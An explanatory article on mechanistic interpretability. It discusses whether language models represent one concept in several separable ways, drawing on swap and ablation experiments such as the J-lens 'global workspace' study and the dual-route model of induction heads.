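# Functional modularity in large language models and what a general theory of their internals would need to explain

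## What it would mean for a model to represent one concept several times

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, appends it and repeats. Developers train it on this task with very large collections of writing, and usually train it further to follow instructions. Training sets billions of numerical weights, but nobody writes the rules the model uses to produce its answers, so researchers have to run experiments afterwards to find out what the weights do. Their field is called mechanistic interpretability.

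Functional modularity is the use of different internal parts for different functions. In a language model, the functions may be whole abilities, such as grammar and arithmetic, or different uses of a single concept. For example, a model that reads a Spanish text can continue writing in Spanish, and it can also state that the text is in Spanish. It is not obvious from the model's behavior whether both abilities use the same internal state.

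### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which often but not always correspond to words or meaningful parts of words (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024, *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*). At each token position, the model keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. Meta's small OPT-125M model, for instance, keeps 768 numbers per position and passes them through 12 layers.

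Each layer takes this vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* (2022), a forum post on the OPT models, expresses the computation as a running sum of the starting vector, the output of the first layer's attention block, the output of its feed-forward block, and so on through the later layers. Because layers add to the vector rather than replace it, layer 10 can still use what layer 3 added, unless a layer in between cancels it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

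The attention blocks consist of attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to the current one. The feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, shows how the two work together in his part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. In the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model combines the tokens "Michael" and "Jordan" at the position of "Jordan", and feed-forward blocks then look up stored facts about him, including basketball and Chicago. The prompt has not yet mentioned sport at that point, and the model retrieves "basketball" and outputs it only later. A subset of components and connections that suffices for a task in this way is called a circuit.

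A concept such as "basketball" is usually spread across several of the numbers in the vector. Single neurons and single attention heads also respond to several kinds of feature, which is why *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) concludes that networks do not divide naturally into their architectural components. Researchers look instead for directions. The activations, which are the numbers the model computes on a given input, define a point in a space with one dimension for each entry in the vector. A direction is a line in that space along which a concept is said to vary. A model can hold more directions than the space has dimensions, with some overlap between them, provided that only a few are active at a time. This is called superposition.

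### Reading and changing a direction

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a concept from a model's activations. For example, they might collect activations on Spanish and non-Spanish passages and fit a line between the two groups. If the probe works on new passages, the information is present in the activations and easy to extract. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, because a probe only finds correlations.

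Steering and ablation test how a model uses its representation of a concept. Steering adds a multiple of the concept's direction v to the residual stream h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. It shows how the model behaves when the concept is more strongly represented, but a large α can produce activations that never occur on real text, and the direction that is best for detecting a concept may not be the best for steering. Ablation removes a component or direction, for example by setting the projection of h on v to zero, and shows which behaviours depend on it.

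A swap exchanges an activation's components along two concept directions. Suppose the residual stream has a component of 5 along the Spanish direction and 1 along the French direction, and the two directions are at right angles. After the swap, the components are 1 and 5, and the rest of the activation stays the same. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic paper on which Nanda was commenting, gives a simple example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. When the researchers swap the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer becomes 6. A swap is more informative than an ablation here because a damaged model can fail in many ways but is unlikely to produce the correct answer for an ant.

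### Spanish, and four ways to carry it

The same paper gives a model a short passage whose language is evident but never stated, and sets four kinds of task. The model has to continue the passage, say whether it switches language partway through, name the language, or answer a question that depends on the language, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it. These are four operations on one concept: things that the model does with "Spanish" on a given occasion. An instantiation is an internal state or mechanism that carries the concept for at least one of them. (A swap changed some of these operations and left others alone, which is why the example is a good one to start from.)

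The simplest arrangement is one shared representation. The model identifies the text as Spanish once and writes this along one direction, where every operation reads it. Nanda, writing alongside Dehaene and colleagues, gives a reason to expect this for widely used concepts. If many circuits produce a concept and many others use it, a consistent direction per layer is the efficient solution, much as good code has clear interfaces between its parts. He adds that a concept produced by only one circuit and read by only one other may well not use the shared direction. If the representation is shared, a clean swap should change all four operations together.

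Recoding is a variation on this, in which there is still only one representation at any depth but its direction changes from layer to layer. Such changes do occur. Researchers can apply the unembedding to a middle layer as though concepts kept the same coordinates throughout the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the resulting readouts as uninterpretable in earlier layers, where a method that corrects for each layer's coordinates recovers meaningful content. So a probe that works at layer 10 and fails at layer 30 is not evidence of two representations. The timing of an intervention can also make one representation look like two. If one operation reads the concept at layer 10 and another reads it at layer 30, swapping the concept at layer 20 affects only the second operation, although both depend on the same chain of states.

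With parallel instantiations, two or more states carry the concept in the same forward pass (one run of the input through all the layers), and different operations depend on different states. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) offers a comparison for tasks, using prompts that contain worked examples. Researchers can decode the task from the model's activations, and they can also extract a vector that restores the model's accuracy on a prompt with no examples. The paper treats the decodable task information and the vector as different types of task representation.

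There may also be no common representation of Spanish, only heuristics specific to each task. The model could continue the passage because certain words tend to follow others, detect a French sentence because its tokens are improbable there, and name the language from a handful of very common words. Networks do use such heuristics. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that recognise elephants by the texture of their hide and fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding them. The difference between a heuristic and a parallel instantiation is a matter of degree and depends on how well the state generalises. A state should count as an instantiation of the concept if it tracks Spanish across poetry, recipes and text with the common words removed, but not if it only responds to "el" and "que".

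### What a dissociation can establish

The method for telling these arrangements apart comes from the study of brain damage. Mahowald and colleagues describe people with global aphasia, who have lost almost all language but can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect. Taken alone, this is a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another. Neuroscientists' gold standard, as Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) put it in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, is a double dissociation, in which damage to a second region produces the reverse pattern.

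The same logic applies to swaps. The figures below are invented, and each is the share of trials in which a model reading a Spanish passage behaves as if the passage were French.

| Intervention | Names the language as French | Continues the passage in French |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Swap along direction P | 95% | 3% |
| Swap along direction Q | 4% | 90% |

An experimenter who had tried only direction P would have a single dissociation, which is not enough to conclude that the model writes Spanish from a different representation than the one it uses to name the language. Both operations might read P, with continuation being more robust to the swap. Naming the language may depend on P alone, whereas the next word can also be predicted from the context, since every word so far has been Spanish and a Spanish plural is likely after "los" regardless. The experimenter could test this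 by increasing the strength of the swap. If the 3% rose to 70% at triple strength, a single shared representation would still be a good explanation.

A backup route would produce the same table. The swap changes the activations, but the Spanish words are still in the prompt, and a later layer can work out the language again and write it back. Researchers can block such a route if they know where it runs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a control that used two-step questions like the one about the spider. It split the model's representation of the unspoken middle step into a part along directions that dispose the model to say particular words and a remainder. Swapping the remainder still changed the answer on 28% of trials, which looked like a second route. Holding the word-related part at its original values, so that the swapped concept could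 not re-enter there, reduced the figure to 6%, so most of the apparent second route had run through the word-related part.

The direction may also be a poor estimate. Nanda expects ablating an estimated direction to remove only a fraction of the concept, and the rest could be enough for one operation but not for another. An ablation might also damage the model generally and affect one task more only because that task is harder. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) addresses this by comparing the intact model with one that lost the parameters of interest and one that lost randomly chosen parameters.

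The swap along Q flips continuation and spares naming, which should not happen if continuation were only harder to disrupt than naming. Double dissociations like this are better evidence of separate parts than single dissociations, but they are not proof. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites Plaut and Shallice (1993), who showed that graded damage to a small network can produce double dissociations without separate modules. The 2026 paper also warns that a lesion puts a model in conditions it never met in training, so it treats the outcome as a stress test rather than a measurement of what the lesioned part normally does.

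A search for lesions in real language models gives the worry some support, because deficits that look like opposites came from heavily overlapping damage. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model answer like a person with Broca's aphasia (halting, ungrammatical speech) or Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech that makes little sense). Across 13 pairs of lesions, the two sets shared 517 heads. After the researchers excluded 134 heads that were tied in both rankings, 383 shared heads remained, compared with 156 expected by chance.

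Even if damage is ruled out, the Spanish case has another possible explanation. Direction Q might mean "write in French" rather than "this passage is French". The model would then represent two related concepts once each, and the table would look the same. To show that the model represents one concept twice, an experimenter needs evidence that P and Q both track the language of the passage and that they drive different operations. The author question helps test whether P tracks the language. If P only made the model output the word "French", swapping it would change the named language but would not lead the model to name a French novelist.

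### Three senses of modularity

Researchers have no agreed definition of modularity for neural networks. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* points this out, notes that different definitions often give different results, and finds no strong evidence either way in the two OPT models it examines. Much of the confusion comes from using "module" to mean three different things.

A module can be a specialised part, one that does a particular job. *Modularity in Cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) bases its whole notion of modularity on functional specialisation. In a network, such a part would be a group of neurons or attention heads that serves one function and little else.

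Parts are separable if an intervention can change one without changing the others. They need not be specialised neurons. Suppose concept A is the sum of two neurons' activations and concept B is the difference. Deleting either neuron damages both concepts. But the sum and the difference are directions at right angles, so a researcher can erase A completely without changing B.

Saha and colleagues looked for this situation in trained networks. They apply a linear map to a layer's activations, divide the result into a block for function A, a block for function B and a remainder, then delete one block and map back. The map may be limited to reordering neurons, or it may also rotate the space or stretch it within limits. They tested this on small recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks, using one task that requires responding opposite to a stimulus and another that requires judging which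 stimulus is stronger. In networks with tanh neurons, a common type, deleting neurons scored 0.00 on their index of double dissociation. Allowing rotation raised the score to 0.37, and allowing stretching raised it to 0.47. Earlier researchers had judged such networks non-modular because they looked only at neurons.

The paper also reports that syntax and semantics occupy separable subspaces in language models. The evidence for this is weaker, because the paper tested whether each subspace retrieves sentences with matching grammar or matching meaning, not whether the model loses one ability and keeps the other. Still, the count of shared heads in the aphasia result above cannot rule out separable directions within those heads.

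The third sense is the philosopher Jerry Fodor's, and it is much stricter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists the nine features he used to characterise mental modules in 1983, including speed, mandatory operation and a restricted subject matter. The most important is informational encapsulation, which means that a module cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind while it processes its input. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. Later theorists dropped this requirement. The philosopher Peter Carruthers did so explicitly because he wanted to call reasoning and planning modular too.

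Which sense of modularity matters depends on the claim. The claim that a model represents "Spanish" twice requires separable parts, but not dedicated neurons or barriers between the parts. The same is true of the practical claim that a developer can change what a model reports without changing what it does. Calling a set of heads "the language-naming circuit" implies that they are specialised, so the researcher has to check what else those heads do.

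Encapsulation is relevant only to claims that some information cannot reach a part of the model. For example, someone might claim that what the prompt asserts cannot affect a model's detection of foreign sentences. One could test this by telling the model, falsely, that the whole passage is in one language and seeing whether detection suffers. A dissociation between detecting and naming would not support the claim. A related claim, that a model cannot report some information it uses, is about information flowing out of a part rather than into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the other side of encapsulation. The architecture imposes neither barrier, since every later layer can read what an earlier layer has written to the residual stream. Anyone who claims a barrier therefore has to show that the trained weights prevent later layers from using that information.

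## Using a language or a character count, and naming it

The swap from Spanish to French comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. The researchers looked for directions that make a model more likely to say particular words, then tested which of its abilities depend on those directions. They ran most of the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

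### How the J-lens finds a direction for each word

Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. If a researcher nudges the residual stream at one token position in a middle layer, the later layers carry the nudge forward, and the model's final activations change at that position and at later ones. For a very small nudge the change is linear, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. On a single prompt, this matrix mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever that prompt happens to make it do. The researchers average over many prompts to isolate the general tendency. For each layer they compute

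J = average of ∂z(t′) / ∂h(t)

where h(t) is the residual stream at position t in that layer, and z(t′) is the residual stream near the end of the model at position t′. The average runs over every t, every t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 short prompts that resemble the model's training text.

Researchers then multiply J by the unembedding matrix U to get UJ, which has one row per token. The row for "Spanish" is a direction in the middle layer, and adding a little of it makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to output "Spanish" at that point or later. The paper calls these rows J-lens vectors. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J, apply the model's usual normalisation, multiply by U and list the highest-scoring tokens. For the question about the animal that spins webs, the list includes "spider" although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

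The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so J-lens vectors in the right amounts could add up to almost any activation. The J-space is the much smaller set of activations that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce in nonnegative amounts. For a given activation, a search algorithm picks the J-lens vectors that reconstruct it best. Their sum is the activation's J-space part, and the rest is the remainder. The J-space part never explains more than 10% of the variance in Sonnet 4.5's activations. The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they mainly give the next token.

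A swap exchanges how much of two J-lens vectors an activation contains. The vectors usually overlap, which makes this less simple than it was for the right-angled directions in the previous section. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Spanish direction is (1, 0), the French direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (5.6, 0.8). Projecting the activation onto each direction gives 5.6 for Spanish and 4.0 for French. But 3 of the 4.0 is Spanish counted again because of the overlap, and the activation is really 5 parts Spanish plus 1 part French. The swap solves for these two coordinates and exchanges them, which gives 1 part Spanish plus 5 parts French, or (4, 4). In general,

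h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where V has the two J-lens vectors as its columns, c holds the two coordinates and σ exchanges them.

### Naming the language and writing in it

The language experiment used eight passages and the four kinds of task described earlier: continuing the passage, detecting a switch of language, naming the language, and answering a question that depends on it. The swap changed the model's answers on the last two tasks in essentially every trial. With Spanish swapped for French, the model named the language as French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Its answer to how to say hello changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and its answer for the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc.

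The model's performance on the other two tasks barely changed. It continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and when the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text, it still answered that the passage switched languages.

The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readouts at similar rates in all four tasks, so only the swap revealed the difference between them. Someone who only read the activations would probably have concluded that all four operations used the same state.

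How large the difference is depends on where the researchers intervened. They applied the swap only at the question's tokens, so attention heads could still fetch information from the passage's original activations. That information was also available for naming the language, yet the answer flipped anyway, so naming and continuation do seem to get the language in different ways on these prompts. But the difference could just be where the language is read from. Naming might read "Spanish" at the question while continuation reads it from the passage, perhaps even along the same J-lens vector.

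The swap is also a weak test of switch detection, because it exchanges two coordinates without deleting either. When a Spanish passage contains a French sentence, both languages may be active at the question tokens, and both would still be active after the swap. A model that compared them would still detect two languages. Setting both coordinates to their values on purely Spanish text would be a stricter test.

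Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, attributes the continuation result to practice. The model continued so much text in training that it does this automatically, much as a person speaks grammatically without thinking about grammar. That is plausible, although the experiment doesn't vary the amount of practice. It explains switch detection less well, because there the model has to answer an explicit question about the passage. A simpler explanation for that task is that noticing a mismatch doesn't require identifying either language.

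### Counting characters

The second experiment avoids the problem of position because its swap covers every position in the prompt. Much of the training text for models has line breaks at a fixed width. To predict where a line will end, a model needs some measure of how many characters the line already contains.

The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 eleven short passages with such line breaks and gave it three tasks: continue the passage with suitable line breaks, state the number of characters in a line, or give the first letter of that number. The model did all three correctly on nearly every trial. They then mapped every count in the forties to the corresponding count in the sixties.

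In one example, the model's stated count changed from 46 to 65, and its answer to the first-letter question changed from F, for "forty", to S, for "sixty". The line still broke in the same place. Across the eleven passages, the answers to both questions reliably followed the swap, but the line breaks did not.

Unlike "Spanish", the count wasn't always in the J-space. Number words were almost entirely absent from the readouts when the model only had to continue the text. In the example, they appeared at twenty positions when the question asked for the count, and at more when it asked for the first letter, even though that answer contained no number. So the J-space doesn't simply hold the words that the model is about to output.

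The swap shows little if, without number words, the coordinates for "forty-six" and "sixty-six" are both close to zero. Exchanging them then does almost nothing, and the line should break in the same place whatever the model uses to choose the break. The better evidence is that the model breaks its lines correctly while the number directions carry almost no information about the count, so some other state must carry the information it needs. That state could be a second representation of the count, or it could track a related quantity, such as how much room is left on the line. A researcher would have to find that state and change it to tell which.

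Other properties of text show the same pattern. The researchers put one of two questions before the same passage, so any difference in the readouts at the passage's tokens had to come from the question. When asked to predict the next word where the grammar called for an adjective, the model supplied "unacceptable", and no word for "adjective" appeared in the readouts. When asked which part of speech would come next, it answered correctly, and words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. The same was true of verb tense and dialect. For example, the model continued a British passage with "colour", but the name of the dialect appeared in the readouts mainly when the question asked for it.

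### Splitting a concept into two parts

The experiments so far compare operations. The researchers also compared the part of a single concept's representation inside the J-space with the part outside it.

They obtained a vector for each concept without the J-lens by asking the model to talk about the concept, recording the residual stream just before it answered, and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space part, which was a sum of up to 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. To test the two parts, they asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They swapped its choice for another item using only one of the two parts, and counted a success if the new item was among the five most likely outputs.

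A similar test of reasoning used 90 two-step questions like the one about the spider. The vector for the unstated middle step came from prompts with varied hints about that step and varied questions about it. Its J-space part, a sum of up to 25 J-lens vectors, held roughly 10–15% of the variance. A trial succeeded if the answer implied by the new middle step became the model's first choice.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the five likeliest reports | New answer ranked first on two-step questions |
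|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part's large effect in the reports column is partly a consequence of the method, because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output. The J-space part makes up 6–7% of the variance, so it is normally about a quarter as long as the remainder, but the researchers scaled the two to equal size in this test. The 59% and 5% figures therefore compare their effects at equal strength, not their contributions in normal operation. The last row is better evidence that reports depend on the J-space, because even the remainder's small effect disappeared when the swapped concept could not enter the J-space further on.

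The two-step questions are more informative because the model never has to say the middle step. However, the J-lens vector for "spider" might contain a little of the answer, "8", so swapping it for the "ant" vector could change the answer directly, without any reasoning about ants. To check this, the researchers compared swaps of the middle step with swaps of the answer at different depths. The middle-step swap took effect about 17% earlier, as expected if the model works out the animal first and then uses it to find the number of legs.

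These results support the view that naming a concept and reasoning with it use the same representation. They provide much less evidence about what the remainder does. The remainder is everything the J-lens vectors did not reconstruct, so it may contain another representation of the concept, things that tend to accompany the concept, or both.

### Naming a word and avoiding it

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports in an appendix that a single J-lens vector can matter to different operations at different depths. The prompts implied a concept without naming it, for example by describing a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. The model had to name either the implied country or a different one. The researchers chose 63 items on which it did both tasks well and ablated the implied concept's J-lens vector in either an early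 or a late band of layers. With the model's depth scaled from 0 to 100, the early band was 38–54 and the late band was 75–92.

Late ablation made the model less likely to output "France" whichever question it was answering. Early ablation left naming essentially unchanged, but the model became about five times as likely to output "France" when it was supposed to avoid the word. Ablating a different concept from the same category had a much smaller effect on avoidance. The model apparently uses the early vector to identify which word to suppress and the late one to output a word.

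These results have the form of a double dissociation, because early ablation damages avoiding and late ablation damages naming. But late ablation could hardly have damaged avoiding, since it lowers the probability of the word the model had to avoid. Both interventions also act on the direction for the same word, corrected for each layer's coordinates, so a single chain of states could produce both results if avoiding and naming use it at different depths.

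The result shows that a model can still name a concept without the early vector. Later layers may work out "France" again from the croissants and the tower, or recover it from activity outside the J-space. Naming also started from a high success rate, so it may have tolerated more disruption. If a model still names a concept after an ablation in one band of layers, researchers can't rule out that naming uses that direction in other layers.

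### Removing the most active words

The researchers also weakened the J-space as a whole. At every token position, they removed the ten most active J-lens directions across a narrower or wider band of layers. They kept the directions for any words among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation wouldn't simply stop the model from saying its answer. Anthropic's summary describes this as deleting the J-space entirely, which is too strong because the procedure removes only ten directions at each position and makes exceptions.

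They then tested the model on fourteen tasks. Even the heaviest ablation barely affected five of them: answering multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The ablated Sonnet 4.5 fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on seven others: decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, multi-step reasoning, translating and writing sonnets. The last two tasks used the same maths problems, with the model writing out its working in one and answering directly in the other. The ablation reduced performance much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it could read back its intermediate results.

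The paper interprets this as the loss of flexible reasoning with automatic processing intact. Some results fit that description, especially multi-step reasoning, where performance fell to near zero. Trivia fits less well, because it was one of the tasks where performance fell the most, yet Anthropic's summary lists the recall of simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space.

Another division fits the two lists about as well. In the five robust tasks, the model chooses from a small set of answers or copies something from the prompt, while in the seven fragile ones it has to produce words that aren't in the prompt. Removing directions that promote words could damage the fragile tasks more, even if both groups rely on equally flexible reasoning. The exception for likely next tokens protects the word the model is about to output, but not the words it will need later. A multiple-choice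 version of the two-step questions would help separate the explanations. If accuracy still collapsed, the damage would be to the reasoning.

### The missing reverse intervention

In each of these comparisons between naming and continuing, the intervention changes what the model reports but has little effect on what it writes next. An experiment on attention heads had a similar result. The researchers told the model that they might have planted a thought in its activations, and asked it to name the thought. Ablating the 1% of heads in the relevant layers that were best at copying J-lens vectors from one token position to another reduced the rate at which the model named the planted concept from 54% to 9%. On ordinary text, the same ablation changed the model's preferred next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads.

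The paper reports no intervention that makes a model continue a Spanish passage in French while still naming the language as Spanish, and none that moves the line break without changing the stated count. The evidence therefore shows only a single dissociation between using a language or a count and naming it, which may just mean that continuation is harder to disturb than naming.

The paper comes closest to the reverse pattern in a comparison of measurements. The researchers asked the model to imagine that a JavaScript snippet was Python, that a present-tense sentence was in the past, that a noun was a verb, or that a lowercase word was in capitals. For each property, they tracked the J-lens score of its name and a separate probe for the property itself, with the probe's J-space part removed.

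The instruction typically raised the name's score by several standard deviations, while the probe stayed within about one standard deviation of its starting value. Text that had the property raised the probe by three to six standard deviations but sometimes barely affected the name's score. For instance, a sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations but left "past" far down the list of readouts. The name of a property and some other trace of it can evidently vary independently. This shows that the model contains two signals, but not that the one the probe measures controls what the model writes.

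An intervention could test that with methods the paper already uses. A researcher could compute the difference between a model's activations on Spanish and French passages, remove the J-space part, and swap the remainder throughout a Spanish passage while holding the J-space at its original values. If the model then wrote French but still named the language as Spanish, that would be a double dissociation. The model would probably still name Spanish, since swapping the remainder almost never changed a report in the concept-splitting experiment, but whether it would write French is unknown.

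### Limits of the lens and responses from outside

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can name only concepts with single-token names. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot". This affects the dissociations because a swap can fail when the model uses a state that the J-lens doesn't capture. The researchers suspect that this explains some of their failed swaps. In a related test, swapping small number words at normal strength never redirected the answer. The paper leaves open whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in directions other than those for the number tokens.

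They tried to extend the method to longer names by averaging the activations at the end of passages that a given word would naturally continue. Swapping the resulting vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names did not. However, the extended method sometimes reads out the final answer in early layers, before the intermediate steps.

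*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also acknowledges that the J-lens lists concepts without showing how they relate to one another, and that some readouts make no sense. The paper gives no way to predict whether a new task will depend on the J-space, and it doesn't identify the mechanism that puts a concept there. It doesn't claim that processing outside the J-space consists of encapsulated modules.

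The paper's title draws a comparison with the global workspace, a theory of the brain in which specialised, encapsulated processors share information through a common channel. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory, largely accept the paper's interpretation of the swaps. They interpret the character-count experiment as showing that the same information can pass from an automatic form to an accessible one on demand. They compare the gap between using and reporting information to visual illusions that change what people say they see but not necessarily how they move their hands. However, the workspace comparison fits the shared channel better than the processors, because the experiments haven't isolated a processor for continuing Spanish text or for breaking lines.

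Dehaene and Naccache also point out that the J-space's directions run through the same units that carry everything else, rather than through a dedicated population. In the previous section's terms, the swaps are evidence of separability but give no reason to expect specialised neurons.

In their first draft, they objected that the paper had not shown concepts entering the J-space in an all-or-none way, as their theory requires. The researchers later added a test in which they blended the input vectors for two country names and followed the mixture through the layers. In the early layers, both the J-space part of the activation and the remainder reflected the blend. About halfway through the model, the J-space part had settled on one country in most trials, while the remainder was often still in between. In later layers, both had settled. So the two parts can differ at some depths, although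 their eventual agreement suggests that they don't operate independently.

Sonnet 4.5's weights are not public, so outside researchers can't rerun the experiments on it. Nanda's contribution to the commentaries by Dehaene and colleagues includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. Anthropic has released code for the core methods, and Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting model internals, hosts a demonstration on open-weight models. To reproduce the language result, researchers would need to repeat the swaps, preferably on many more than eight passages. Readouts alone would not be enough, because "Spanish" appeared in them during all four tasks.

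## Copying a word by its tokens and by its meaning

Research on copying includes interventions in both directions, unlike the experiments on languages and character counts. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that a model can repeat a word from earlier in its prompt either by copying its tokens one at a time or by copying the meaning of the whole word and then spelling it out. They found a set of attention heads for each route and ablated each set.

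The idea comes from research on reading. People can recognise a familiar word as a unit or sound it out letter by letter. After a brain injury, some people develop deep dyslexia, in which they lose the ability to sound words out but keep much of the ability to recognise them. One patient with this condition read "canary" aloud as "parrot". In the opposite condition, surface dyslexia, people can read only by sounding words out.

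### How an induction head copies a token

The token route depends on induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. Suppose the prompt is A B C D E A B, where each letter stands for an arbitrary token. The model should predict C. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) breaks the process into steps. First, a previous-token head records at each position which token came just before, so the position of C records that B preceded it. Then, at the second B, the induction head attends to the position with that record and makes C more likely as the next token. The match doesn't depend on what B and C mean, so it works on nonsense too.

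Researchers find these heads by giving the model a random sequence twice. If the sequence has N tokens, the token at position i in the second copy also appeared at position i − N, and the token that followed it is at i − N + 1. A head's induction score is the average attention it pays to that position:

I = 1/(N − 1) × Σ a(i, i − N + 1), summed over i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

where a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a sequence of 1,000 tokens. A head that always attended only to the right token would score 1.

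Small models depend heavily on these heads for arbitrary sequences. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all the induction heads reduced Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

Copying one token at a time can't explain translation, however. "Pommes de terre" and "potatoes" split into different numbers of tokens, and the tokens don't correspond to one another.

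### Finding heads that copy whole words

Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that carry a whole word. Their example is "waxwing", which the model receives as the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies single tokens should help the model predict "w" at the start of the word, while a head that carries the whole word should also help with "ax", one step later.

To test this, they wrote a line of random tokens ending in "waxwing", then repeated the random tokens and added "w". The next token should be "ax". In a corrupted version of the prompt, the first line contained different tokens, so the model had nothing to copy. They recorded a head's output at the last random token before the second "w" and patched it into the corrupted prompt, which means that they overwrote the head's output at the same position there. The head's concept-copying score is the average rise in the probability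 of the word's second token:

concept-copying score = average of [P(second token) with the patch − P(second token) without it]

For the token-copying score, they replaced the words with random tokens and measured the rise in the probability of the first one.

The researchers scored every head in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b on token copying and concept copying, using 1,024 names and other multi-token subjects from a dataset of facts. The two scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b and negatively correlated in the other three models. Some heads also raised the probability of a second random token, but the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real names. This suggests that the concept heads copy meaningful units rather than arbitrary runs of tokens.

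The two sets of heads also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b was about to copy "windowpane", the token heads attended to "window" and the concept heads attended to "ane", the word's last token, where earlier research suggests that models gather a word's meaning. The division isn't strict, because the third-best token head in that model attended to both. Single heads had tiny effects. Even the best concept head in Llama-2-7b, which scored about ten times higher than the next, raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011. The researchers had to ablate many heads together to affect behaviour noticeably.

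### What each ablation did

The main test gave the model a list of ten words and then a second list with their translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies, and the model had to supply the tenth item of the second list. Another version used random tokens instead of words. Each task had 1,024 prompts, and an answer counted as correct if its first token was right. The researchers ablated the heads in order of their scores, replacing each head's output with its average on ordinary text. The results for Llama-2-7b were as follows.

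| Task | Token heads ablated | Concept heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Translating words, giving synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Falls sharply |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Putting English words in capitals | Little change | Little change |

Ablating about 80 concept heads, or 8% of the model's 1,024, produced the largest gap between translation and nonsense copying. The model still copied English words after either ablation, as expected if each route can copy them on its own.

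With the top 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7b also started to paraphrase. When given a sentence from Nabokov's *Pale Fire* twice and asked to write it again, the intact model reproduced it exactly. The ablated model kept most of the content but reordered it, changing "in many cases have caught myself" to "have caught myself many times". Llama-3-8b, asked to copy a Python loop that selects every second item from a list, wrote an equivalent one-line list comprehension.

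In these examples, the model loses the wording of a text but keeps its meaning. The examples are few, however, and the researchers chose to ablate 32 heads because ablating more could stop the model from copying at all. The other models did worse. Llama-2-7b and OLMo-2-7b wrote Python that was not equivalent to the original, and Pythia-6.9b turned the Nabokov sentence into a statement that the writer agreed with his own comments. The examples also do not show that the concept heads produce the paraphrases. If they do, ablating some of those heads as well should make the paraphrases less faithful to the original meaning.

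### How strong the double dissociation is

In Llama-2-7b, the two ablations together form a double dissociation between nonsense copying and translation, so neither task can simply be the harder one.

The researchers chose the token heads because they copy random tokens, so removing enough of them was almost certain to damage that copying. The damage to translation from removing the concept heads is more informative, because the search for those heads used only copying, not translation. The selection method also didn't guarantee that removing either set of heads would spare the other task.

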